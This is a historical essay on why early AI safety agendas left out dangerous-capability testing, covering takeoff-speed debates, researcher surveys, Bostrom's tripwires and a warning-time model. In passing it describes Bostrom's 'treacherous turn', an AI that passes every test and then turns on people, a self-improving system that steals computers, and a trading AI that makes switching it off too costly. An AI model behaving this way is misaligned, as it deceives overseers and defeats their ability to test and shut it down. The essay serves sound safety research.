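The Cyber Grand Challenge fully meets the first two parts of the four-part test, and Bostrom's tripwires meet the last two. If DARPA had repeated its contest every year, and the White House subcommittee had agreed on a score at which to restrict the winning programs, the government would have had a dangerous-capability evaluation in 2016. This would have required only an agreement between people working on different problems, not new technology.

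| Proposal | Names a dangerous ability | Tests real systems | Sets a level or tracks distance | Ties the result to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's tripwires | Partly: escape and other transgressions | No: for future machines | Yes: the alarm's trigger | Yes: automatic shutdown |
| Grace's six domains | No, though factoring can break encryption | Yes: past records | Partly: pace, with no danger level | No |
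| AI Impacts on sudden jumps | No | No: history of technology | Partly: size of past jumps | No |
| Hernández-Orallo's ability evaluation | No | Yes: methods for testing AI | No | No |
| Brundage's model | No: abilities relevant to jobs | No: a design for a model | Partly: would extrapolate progress | No: general help to policy |
| OpenAI's living metric | No | Yes | Partly: progress, with no danger level | No: guides research only |
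| OpenAI's search for a secret breakthrough | Partly: malicious use of an unspecified advance | Partly: traces of systems in use | No | No |
| White House milestones | No: general AI | No: expert judgement | Partly: signs that general AI is near | Partly: reports to senior officials |
| Federal research plan | No | Yes: benchmarks and testbeds | No | Partly: purchasing, and release after evaluation |
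| DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge | Yes: exploiting software flaws | Yes | No | No |

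## Why measurement was not treated as safety research

By August 2016, people in and around the field had lists of dangerous abilities, contests that scored real programs, and designs for alarms that would shut a machine down. The four early agendas do not explain why they omit measurement, so the explanation has to come from the reasons their authors gave for choosing other topics, from documents of the same years, or from what the authors said later.

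A good explanation should also predict something that could have turned out false. For example, if distrust of tests kept measurement out of the agendas, researchers who trusted tests should have been more willing to propose it. The table applies this check to three explanations from the individual cases, all based on positions the authors took in print.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What the agendas contain | Strength |
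|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of tests | Researchers who trust tests propose measuring danger | Amodei and colleagues propose experiments for every problem, none of them on dangerous abilities | Moderate for MIRI, weak for the rest |
| Avoidance of extreme scenarios | Researchers who discuss superintelligence openly propose it | Soares and Fallenstein discuss superintelligence throughout and do not propose it | Moderate for *Concrete Problems*, none for MIRI |
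| Focus on accidents | Researchers who discuss misuse propose it | Russell and colleagues discuss AI-based cyberattacks and do not propose it | Strong for *Concrete Problems*, weak for FLI |

Each explanation fits one agenda but not another. The agendas may have omitted measurement for different reasons, but a meeting in October 2013 suggests that distrust of tests, at least, mattered less than it seems. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI said he did not believe statistical testing could give even 90% confidence that a superintelligence would behave well, because a policy that works 10,000 times in simulation then has to work in the real world, where conditions differ. Jacob Steinhardt objected to relying entirely on formal proof, and Dario Amodei doubted that a system with statistically trained parts would necessarily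 be dangerous. Both later co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. People on both sides of the argument about testing therefore wrote agendas that did not include measurement.

The focus on accidents is older than *Concrete Problems*. In a January 2014 conversation that MIRI (2014) published in paraphrased form, Steinhardt said he would motivate AI safety by pointing to bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems and to the need to avoid unacceptable software errors. He was discussing how to engage other researchers, so he seems to have chosen this framing at least partly to persuade them.

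### Narrow systems and the training score

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) said that knowing the limits of early models was "often trivial", because a program trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, could do little more than read digits. Two of the paper's four authors, Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. The 2021 paper was arguing for a new research topic rather than explaining why earlier work had omitted it, but the remark is the closest thing to an explanation from the original authors.

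A language model can do far more than its training score shows. The score is an average, over all N words in a text, of how badly the model predicted each one:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(*wᵢ*)

Here p(*wᵢ*) is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose one word in 100,000 is the single-digit answer to a sum, and the model goes from guessing among the ten digits to always being right. Its error on those words falls from ln 10, about 2.3, to zero, but L falls by only 2.3 ÷ 100,000, or 0.000023. A developer watching L would not notice that the model had learned to add, and would have to test it on sums to find out.

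The evidence fits the explanation that the agendas omitted measurement because early systems were narrow. Their authors considered those systems too limited to be worth examining, and at least some changed their minds once general models appeared. In *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the LessWrong discussion of the 2014 document, the reader who wanted capability monitoring added that even a primitive prototype is very valuable for thinking about safety. One of the agenda's authors agreed, but replied that no prototype of a general system existed. The author did not think the practical systems of the day were close enough to general AI for work on them to have a high chance of being relevant later. By 2021, models had surprised their own designers, and Schulman and Steinhardt urged large research groups to scan models for abilities nobody had yet observed.

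This is strong evidence, because some of the same people reached a different conclusion after the systems changed. But it explains only why nobody searched for latent abilities. Developers of a program that finds security holes know exactly what it is for, yet its score can still rise each year until the program becomes dangerous.

These researchers had also imagined latent abilities. At the 2013 meeting, Amodei described a vision system, roughly as good as the human visual cortex, that Google might build within 10 or 20 years. Yudkowsky asked whether it would work the way the brain does. He found it very plausible that most of the cortex does more or less the same thing, so a system built on the same principle might be good at much more than vision. Amodei answered that nobody would know how close the design was to the human one "until we try it in other things". His answer is a fair description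 of a test for latent abilities, almost three years before *Concrete Problems*, but it concerned a machine that did not exist yet.

### Forecasting as a job for strategists

In April 2013, MIRI (2013) announced that it was shifting its research to the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name at the time for AI with goals that are good for people. It classed work on when AI would arrive separately, and its *2013 in review* (2014) lists the paper "Predicting AGI" under strategic and expository research. In June 2014, *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) said MIRI would finish a few strategy projects and then leave most such work to others, naming Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute first, then FLI and a centre in Cambridge if those two hired researchers. MIRI released its first technical agenda six months later.

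Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, gave his reasons at the October 2013 meeting:

- somebody had to start on the technical problems, because he thought nobody else would;
- technical work attracted the ablest people more easily than strategy did;
- universities took more interest in it;
- other groups had taken over much of the strategy research.

He still thought strategy mattered. He expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build the systems, and he was starting a group, which would include mathematicians from MIRI's workshops, to read a draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. By mid-2014 there was also demand for a purely technical list. According to MIRI's plan, AI researchers had begun to ask what they and their students could do about the problem.

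*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which FLI provided for grant applicants, has the same division. It credits Muehlhauser for a list of strategic projects and MIRI for its technical agenda, and it covers forecasting in a separate chapter.

If this division kept measurement out of the technical agendas, measurement should appear in the strategists' work, and to some extent it does. Grace and Muehlhauser's *Project guide* suggests compiling a list of concrete ways an AI could gain influence over world affairs. Such a list would have been a good starting point for choosing which abilities to test. But the proposal concerned an AI that could already outperform people in any intellectual job. The question was how that AI would turn its abilities into power, and a researcher could answer it without finding out how far off those abilities were.

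A dangerous-capability evaluation requires a strategist's judgement about which abilities matter and an engineer's skill in getting a program to show them. Under MIRI's plan, these people would mostly have worked in different institutions. This split is well documented because MIRI announced it at the time, but there is weaker evidence that it caused the agendas to omit such evaluations. Russell and colleagues covered both forecasting and computer science in one document and still did not suggest testing systems for harmful abilities.

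### The worry about speeding up capabilities

Research on what AI can do might have looked like ordinary AI research, which had plenty of money without charitable funding. It might also have helped developers build stronger systems. Suppose a safety group publishes 100 hacking problems, and the best program solves three. A developer can try fifty variants of the program overnight, keep the one that solves five, and then try variants of that one. Without the problems, the developer would have no quick way to tell which variant was best.

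If the authors worried that testing for danger would speed up AI, we would expect them to have avoided work that helps AI in general, or to have warned against publishing tests. Soares and Fallenstein's criterion of focus fits this prediction, and they noted that far more effort was going into capabilities than into alignment. But they made an exception for decision theory, accepting some help to AI in general because they expected decision theory to make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design. Amodei and colleagues accepted a similar tradeoff when they recommended work on scalable oversight. None of the four agendas warns that such testing would speed up AI, so this explanation rests almost entirely on inference and is the weakest of the three.

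There was also little reason for this worry at the time. In 2016, programs would have scored zero on most tests of dangerous abilities, so the developer in the example would have learned nothing about which variant to keep. For abilities where programs scored above zero, such as exploiting software flaws, testers could have kept the test problems secret, as NIST had done with some of its face-recognition data.

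Researchers now apply the worry more narrowly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, "rather than just testing them, could be sensitive to share". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes better evaluations as a shared interest that may become critical within months, and calls for research on practical thresholds for when a model's abilities pose an unacceptable risk. In 2016, a program trained for a single task had very few capabilities to elicit, so elicitation, the part of evaluation that now seems most sensitive, hardly existed.

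### What the authors have said since

In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, transcribed in Coconote's *Exploring AI Development and Safety*, Amodei says that he and fellow co-founder Chris Olah started the list in *Concrete Problems* while he was putting off another project at Google. People usually discussed AI safety in very abstract terms, and the two wanted to connect it to the machine learning of the time.

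The next speaker, evidently Olah, describes the paper as "almost like kind of political project". Many researchers did not take safety seriously, so the aim was to collect problems that people would accept as reasonable, often ones already in the literature, and to find credible co-authors at several institutions. He talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing. He now thinks the paper did not pick the right problems but was important for building consensus.

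Olah's account suggests another reason for the omission. A list of problems drawn from the literature and limited to those that twenty colleagues would accept is likely to contain familiar ones. Reinforcement-learning researchers had already written about safe exploration, for example, but there was no comparable literature on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities. Measurement could therefore have been left out without anyone objecting to it. Olah was speaking years later and may have misremembered the motives, but an interview from the time supports him. In August 2016, Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that when he became interested in safety, he did what any researcher does and looked into the literature. This does not explain the omission at MIRI, which deliberately chose topics that few people were studying.

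Other co-founders remember how hard it was to talk about powerful AI. One who came to AI from physics had the impression that researchers were still affected by the "AI winter", a period when funding and confidence collapsed, and that ambitious ideas were not allowed. Jack Clark, then a journalist, recalls making graphs in 2014 of results on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. When he tried to publish stories about them, people thought he was "completely mad". A chart of how close AI was to helping with a cyberattack would presumably have been even harder to publish.

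Several of the authors later advocated measurement. In 2021, Steinhardt said in Imbue's *Episode 12 Jacob Steinhardt UC Berkeley* that measuring progress in AI capabilities seemed important. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, he lists better forecasting of capabilities alongside better tools for alignment. Amodei says that he and Paul Christiano first discussed what became Anthropic's scaling policy in late 2022. Their initial idea was to stop scaling at a fixed point until researchers had solved certain safety problems. A single stopping point later seemed strange to them, so they moved to a series of thresholds, with tests and stricter safeguards at each.

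Including Schulman, four of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* had come to support measuring capabilities by the end of 2022. The simplest explanation is that AI systems had changed, which favours the narrow-systems account over the others. But by 2022 researchers could also discuss catastrophic risk with much less embarrassment than in 2016, so their change of mind is not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

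### Was the omission reasonable in 2016?

The decision to leave out measurement was arguably reasonable at the time. The field was tiny. MIRI's fundraising target for all of 2014 was $1.7 million, which it described as a stretch. Most tests for dangerous capabilities would have found nothing. Researchers also had little reason to expect that one training method would soon produce systems with hundreds of unplanned skills. Even Dario Amodei, who saw the importance of scale earlier than most, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had held his "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" since 2017, after these agendas were published. Theoretical problems might take decades to solve, so a researcher could sensibly have spent a year on corrigibility instead of measurement.

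Soares and Fallenstein had already answered part of this defence. They expected the objection that early alignment work might prove irrelevant, and replied that any work done in advance carries this risk and that holding back looked to them like a bias due to "the fear of wasted effort". The same reply applies to early measurement. Testing AI systems on a set of hacking problems once a year would have risked far less effort than developing a theory of logical uncertainty.

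In the LessWrong discussion, a reader listed several existing designs for general AI and asked how far along they would have to be before MIRI engaged with the people building them. The agenda's author promised to take note of any project that started to resolve the theoretical confusions the agenda describes. This was a kind of threshold, but it depended on how well developers understood intelligence rather than on what their system could do, an omission MIRI's own researchers could have noticed.

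In the same discussion, the author worried that developers might succeed without that understanding, by adding heuristics until a system seemed intelligent, and that such a system would be much more likely to be unfriendly. Muehlhauser had said in 2013 that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Such a kluge would have resolved none of the confusions, so MIRI's criterion would have missed the sort of project its researchers feared. Someone tracking what systems could do might have noticed it, unless it improved too quickly. Yudkowsky also gave a reason to track ability against computing power. He was fairly relaxed about the algorithms of 2013 at the computing power they then had, but said he would be much more worried if somebody ran them on a computer the size of the moon.

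The defence therefore succeeds for anyone who declined to build a testing programme in 2016. It is much less convincing for the agendas, which only had to list problems for other people to solve. Soares and Fallenstein included even questions they could not yet state precisely. Adding a paragraph asking how anyone would recognise a dangerous level of ability would have taken them almost no effort.

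## How soon dangerous abilities were expected to show

Omitting a proposal to measure dangerous capabilities would have made sense to anyone who thought the measurements would be useless. A dangerous ability might appear too suddenly for a test to give warning in time, or so obviously that no test was needed. People's views on this depended on how far away they thought human-level AI was and how fast they expected takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it.

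### The case for a fast takeoff

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much an AI would gain each time it put its intelligence into improving itself. He illustrates the question with a nuclear pile, where the key number is *k*, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1 the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows exponentially. He describes three possibilities for AI:

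- **Fizzle** (*k* below 1). Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so an AI that puts work *w* into itself gains only about log(*w*), and the process soon stalls.
- **Combustion** (*k* slightly above 1). AI improves because the whole world economy works on it. No single system contributes more than a small fraction, and growth speeds up gradually.
- **Explosion** (*k* far above 1). One system rewrites its own software, buys or steals more computers, and becomes vastly more intelligent before anyone could have built a new chip factory.

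Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence does not seem to become exponentially harder to increase, because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed for the previous step. He also argued that an AI could use its gains to make its own brain larger or faster, which people have never been able to do with the gains from farming or science.

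Yudkowsky argued that a curve's gentle rise so far is poor evidence about what it will do next. Enrico Fermi's first nuclear pile, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. The level rose this slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons come out after a delay. With the same *k* but no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same rise would have taken about a second and a half. Fermi was safe because he understood uranium well enough to calculate beforehand that the pile would become critical between layers 56 and 57, and Yudkowsky argued that nobody understands intelligence that well.

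Bostrom made a similar case in his book, with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles while recalcitrance halves, progress becomes four times as fast. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another set of notes for the online group reading the book, Bostrom expected effort to grow once AI reached human level, first because success would attract money and later because the AI would do much of the work. Recalcitrance might fall at the same time, since a developer could buy more hardware or let the machine read the whole internet. He thought takeoff would probably last from minutes to years, though he did not exclude decades.

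Some of the group's members were unconvinced. One asked why a machine would not have read most of the internet before it reached human level. This objection has held up well, because developers trained language models on much of the internet while the models were still far below human level.

The notes also question how soon an AI would do most of the work of improving itself. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. The company's work then speeds up by only 0.05%, far too little to set off an intelligence explosion. The feedback becomes strong only when a company's product does a large part of the company's work. Someone could have tracked that share from year to year as a useful early sign of a fast takeoff.

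### The case for gradual growth

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on this question in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural or industrial revolution, in which each invention helps people make others, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. One of Hanson's chapters in the published debate is titled "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". A hockey stick here is a curve that stays flat and then turns sharply upward.

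Yudkowsky attributes the combustion scenario roughly to Hanson, though he adds that Hanson had not confirmed the description. The scenario is gradual only in a relative sense, since Hanson had predicted that the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double. But growth would speed up over time as AI took over one kind of work after another, so people would have some chance to react.

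In 2018, Paul Christiano argued for the gradual view, defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. His two main premises were that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse general AI would have almost as large an effect as a general AI. He concluded that weaker systems should transform the world before an overwhelmingly powerful one exists.

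Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this pattern. He thought the best counterargument was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, whose abilities are so far apart that a chimp-like AI would hardly have been useful. He replied that evolution never selected chimps for their ability to do science, while developers would select every generation of AI for its usefulness.

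### The view that danger was too far off

Many researchers thought the question was premature. In an interview shared on 27 February 2015 in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* (Siegel, 2015), Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but that he did not know how to work on this productively. He repeated the comparison at a conference in San Francisco in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

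Ng was right that the systems of the day were very limited, and his argument had some force against working on solutions, but less against watching for danger. Overpopulation on Mars would be easy to foresee because someone could count the settlers as they arrived by ship. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng adds that people have not landed on the planet yet, which suggests landing as a natural first milestone, but he did not say which ability would be the equivalent for AI.

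### What researchers expected in 2016

The best record of the field's expectations is a survey conducted in the weeks around the publication of *Concrete Problems*. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied.

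Most respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group answered nearly the same question about every occupation. Respondents also estimated dates for a random selection from 32 narrower milestones. The table gives the number of years from 2016 until the combined forecast reached a 50% chance for each event.

| Milestone | Years |
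|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 9.6 |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 33 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 33.8 |
| Routinely and autonomously prove new theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 |
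| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 45 |
| Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 122 |

The forecast date for mathematical research is late 2059. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The release came ten years and five months after the survey and 33 years before the forecast date.

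The proof does not strictly meet the survey's definition, which required machines to work alone, to do so routinely, and to come up with the theorems themselves. Alpöge worked with Claude, and the conjecture was already famous. But the Riemann hypothesis was far harder than a typical theorem in a top journal. Only 31 people answered this question, and a 50% date leaves a substantial chance of an earlier one. Even so, the survey result looks like a large underestimate of how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

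Forecasts also varied widely by region. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a respondent's answer, so a government could not have resolved the disagreement by asking the most eminent researchers.

The typical respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them. Half thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be correct. Müller and Bostrom had earlier surveyed four groups of experts, in 2012 and 2013, who expected superintelligence to follow high-level machine intelligence in less than 30 years (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Most of the profession was thus closer to Hanson and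 Ng than to Yudkowsky on takeoff.

Grace and colleagues also showed respondents Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Of those who answered, 70% considered the problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, a view close to Ng's.

Researchers in the survey estimated when AI would reach the 32 milestones, which included beating the best players of Angry Birds. None of the milestones was a dangerous ability, and the survey had no question about breaking into computers, designing weapons or manipulating people. The closest it had was an example of an easy factual question, about the poisonous substance in oleander plants.

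### No fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that no sign will ever make people agree that general AI is close. He begins with a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time.

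Yudkowsky concludes that people in a group are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so anybody can leave without embarrassment.

Yudkowsky expects many signs that general AI is approaching, but none that everyone would recognize as a warning. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later his own pile sustained one. Outsiders are even less able to predict the date, because it depends on what the best-informed project knows. Researchers also tend to judge how far away general AI is by how hard their work feels with current tools, but those tools can improve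 quickly. Yudkowsky estimates that a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier.

Signs of AI progress are also ambiguous. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that AI had advanced, or that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky believed the second conclusion was mostly right. He thought AlphaGo was better evidence of general progress, but anyone could still argue that Go had turned out to be easy.

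He also describes a panel of well-known AI researchers who agreed that general AI was very far off. He was in the audience and asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50–60%, and within months a new one reached about 70%.

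Yudkowsky saw the survey by Grace and colleagues as further evidence that such forecasts involved little thought, because two nearly identical questions had produced dates more than 75 years apart. Readers of his essay offered a milder explanation. The respondents who were asked about all occupations had first given dates for several specific ones, including one they expected to be automated especially late, and may have felt obliged to give an even later date for all occupations.

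The essay is persuasive against people who wanted to wait for a sign before working on alignment. It is a weaker argument against measuring dangerous abilities, because a capability threshold only requires one developer to decide in advance which test result will make it act, even if the world doesn't agree that general AI is five years away. Fire alarms also work this way, since somebody has to install the detector, choose how much smoke will set it off, and tell people to leave when it rings.

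Taken together, some readers' comments roughly outlined a threshold with a warning time and a rehearsed response. One reader pointed out that people respond to alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood. Another wondered whether to ask machine-learning researchers what their personal fire alarm would be, and a third suggested also asking how much warning it would give.

Yudkowsky would probably have doubted that an agreed alarm could work. He writes that if anyone proposed an alarm, the next person would propose a completely different one. He also describes a "law of continued failure", by which institutions that ignore a distant danger will not suddenly behave competently when they see a sign that it is nearer. This is a serious problem for any safety policy, because a company that has promised to stop at a certain score can still decide, once a model reaches it, that the test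 was flawed. A written promise makes that decision more embarrassing, which helps somewhat if embarrassment is what keeps people from reacting to danger.

### When measurement would have helped

Measurement seems to be of little use under either view of takeoff. A fast takeoff would leave only weeks to act on an alarming result, and if growth is gradual, people will see the danger without measuring it.

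In a post for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised safety researchers to concentrate on fast takeoffs, lasting days to months, where they thought extra early work would make the most difference. In a slow takeoff, which they took to last years or decades, concern would spread through society, and the amount of safety work might grow to hundreds of times the previous total. A fast takeoff would leave no time for this. They thought the field was already concentrating on fast takeoffs. A researcher who followed their advice would have been planning for the situation in which late warnings are least useful, even if they thought that situation unlikely. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord limited the advice to direct technical work. They thought it a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when choosing a wider strategy, and measurement arguably belongs to that wider strategy.

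Both reasons for doing without measurement are weaker than they look. Abilities may rise slowly for years before a fast takeoff begins. Fermi's workers built their nuclear pile one layer at a time, and anyone who knew it would go critical at layer 57 could have counted the layers to see how close it was. Yudkowsky himself listed, among the questions most worth answering, how likely it was that a machine less intelligent than people could start an intelligence explosion because it found it easier to modify itself. He wrote that the answer mattered for knowing how early to worry, but he did not see how to get it. Regular tests of how well programs could improve other programs would have been a start, though not enough without some theory of where the critical point lay.

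Gradual growth can be hard to see. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* asks what happens if AI can fully substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. Suppose human output stays at 100. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. But AI output was only 33 one year before it reached 100, 11 two years before, and just over 1 four years before. An official who relied on economic statistics would have seen almost nothing until the last two or three years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a later forecasting model by Tom Davidson that similarly predicts smooth progress, yet only about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

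Some dangerous abilities would hardly affect the economy. A program that could design a pathogen would not noticeably raise world output, and a group that wanted to misuse it would need it to work only once.

Measurement therefore matters most in a third case, where abilities grow over years but stay partly hidden. There is time to act, but only people who test for the abilities will know they need to. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a later discussion, describes one way this could go wrong. If capabilities grow slowly, researchers may take each small step without carefully evaluating its risk.

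Several people described parts of this case before 2017, and Bostrom came closest. As *Superintelligence 6* summarises him, people may misjudge how quickly AI below human level can improve because they see all such systems as stupid. A program could then become much more capable without observers noticing. Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves better and better as it becomes more intelligent, passes every test in its sealed environment, and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. The AI's abilities can grow slowly in this story, and its developers are reassured throughout. The AI mainly hides its intentions, so the story is mostly a reason to distrust tests of behaviour.

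A member of the reading group suggested that a system might become dangerous by excelling in a single field, such as a trading program that arranges its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful institutions. Amodei's 2013 remark about trying a vision system on other tasks concerns latent ability, and OpenAI's search for a secret breakthrough concerns ability that a developer hides from outsiders. None of these writers combined the ideas of slow growth and hidden ability to conclude that someone should test systems regularly.

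### How much warning a test gives

A simple inequality helps to compare the cases. It is an illustration made up for this purpose and does not come from any of the authors above. Four lengths of time, all in months, matter:

- *D* is the interval between tests.
- *R* is the time a developer or government needs to respond, for example by finishing safeguards.
- *M* is the time a system takes to get from the warning level, where the alarm goes off, to the dangerous level.
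- *T* is the time from the dangerous level to serious harm.

In the worst case, a system reaches the warning level just after a test. The testers find out *D* months later, and the response takes another *R* months. The harm comes *M* + *T* months after the system reached the warning level. The warning is early enough if

*M* + *T* > *D* + *R*

Suppose a laboratory tests every three months and needs six months to respond, so that *D* + *R* = 9.

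| Case | *M* | *T* | *M* + *T* | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, warning only at the dangerous level | 0 | One week | 0.2 | −8.8 |
| Gradual growth, warning only at the dangerous level | 0 | 24 | 24 | 15 |
| Fast takeoff, warning a year before the dangerous level | 12 | One week | 12.2 | 3.2 |

Only the first case makes measurement look pointless. Even daily testing would not help, because the response alone takes six months. The laboratory would have to respond within days, or automatically, as with Bostrom's tripwires. In the last case takeoff is just as fast, but the laboratory has time to respond because it set its warning level low enough. Dismissing measurement therefore requires believing both that takeoff will be fast and that *M* is close to zero, meaning that no test could detect a dangerous ability while it was still developing.

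If the testers miss the ability at the first test because of poor elicitation and find it at the second, the delay before they know doubles to six months. *D* + *R* becomes 12 months, and the last case has only a week to spare. If they miss it twice, the warning comes almost three months too late. With monthly tests, they could miss it twice and still have about three months to spare, provided that they improve their methods between tests, because a test that cannot draw out the ability will miss it however often they run it.

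Nobody knows *M* in advance. Yudkowsky thought nobody could predict even the decade of an intelligence explosion, and the survey's record on mathematics suggests that expert opinion is a poor substitute for data. Tracking test scores over time gives a better estimate. If a program's score on a set of hacking problems has risen by five points a year, and the warning and dangerous levels are ten points apart, *M* is about two years, assuming the pace holds. Evaluators have since begun to collect such data, for instance by tracking how long a task models can complete. A laboratory that had started in 2015 would have recorded zeros on most of its tests for years, but it would have known when the first score rose above zero.

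## From GPT-2 to GPT-4: how measurement entered safety research

In February 2019, two and a half years after MIRI's second agenda, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a neural network that continues a piece of text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained it only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Without specific training for these tasks, GPT-2 could answer questions about a passage, translate and summarise, though less well than specialised systems. In a test that removes a common noun from a children's story, it picked the right noun 93.3% of the time without any practice on the test, against a previous record of 85.7%.

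OpenAI's researchers found these abilities by prompting, which means writing the start of a text whose natural continuation is the answer. To get a summary, they pasted in an article and added "TL;DR:", which people on the internet write before a short version of something long. They did this before announcing the model, so OpenAI knew about the abilities before the public did, but its researchers had to think of a prompt to find each one.

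### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it withheld the full model and published a version less than a tenth of the size. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In May OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with partners in AI and security. It released the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November.

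OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an existing system, because of how people might misuse it. In August 2019 it wrote that findings from a partner, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to release the largest model, but it set no score that would have stopped the release. When it released the 345-million-parameter version, OpenAI said it had considered how easily each size produced coherent text, how soon others could build something similar, and what experts inferred about uses nobody could observe. These were sensible factors, but two people could weigh all of them and reach opposite conclusions.

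*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as a way to buy time to test for bias and prepare for misuse. It recommends that independent auditors examine models during such a release, and suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Auditors chosen by the developer might fear losing access if they shared unflattering results.

The GPT-2 announcement also urged governments to measure progress in the capabilities of such systems. Its authors included Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, all of whom had some interest in tracking AI before 2017. They presented measurement as evidence for decisions about publishing models, a use the early agendas had not mentioned.

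### GPT-3 and the problem of what to ask

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, in 2020, with up to 175 billion parameters. It popularized few-shot prompting, in which a user writes a few solved examples, such as three English words with their French translations, then adds a fourth English word and lets the model continue. The model's parameters don't change. A single network can therefore attempt any task that a user can describe with examples, and no developer can list all such tasks in advance.

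Arithmetic was the best-known surprise. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) reports that GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and to handle four- and five-digit numbers only at 175 billion. OpenAI's researchers had not trained GPT-3 to do sums. They discovered the ability by putting solved sums in the prompt, and reported it when they announced the model.

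OpenAI's researchers also misjudged why GPT-3 failed one of their tests, Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and they suspected that the cause was the type of network or the way they had trained it. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about eight times as much computation, and it beat chance. The researchers had measured GPT-3 correctly, but anyone who relied on their explanation would have expected PaLM to fail too.

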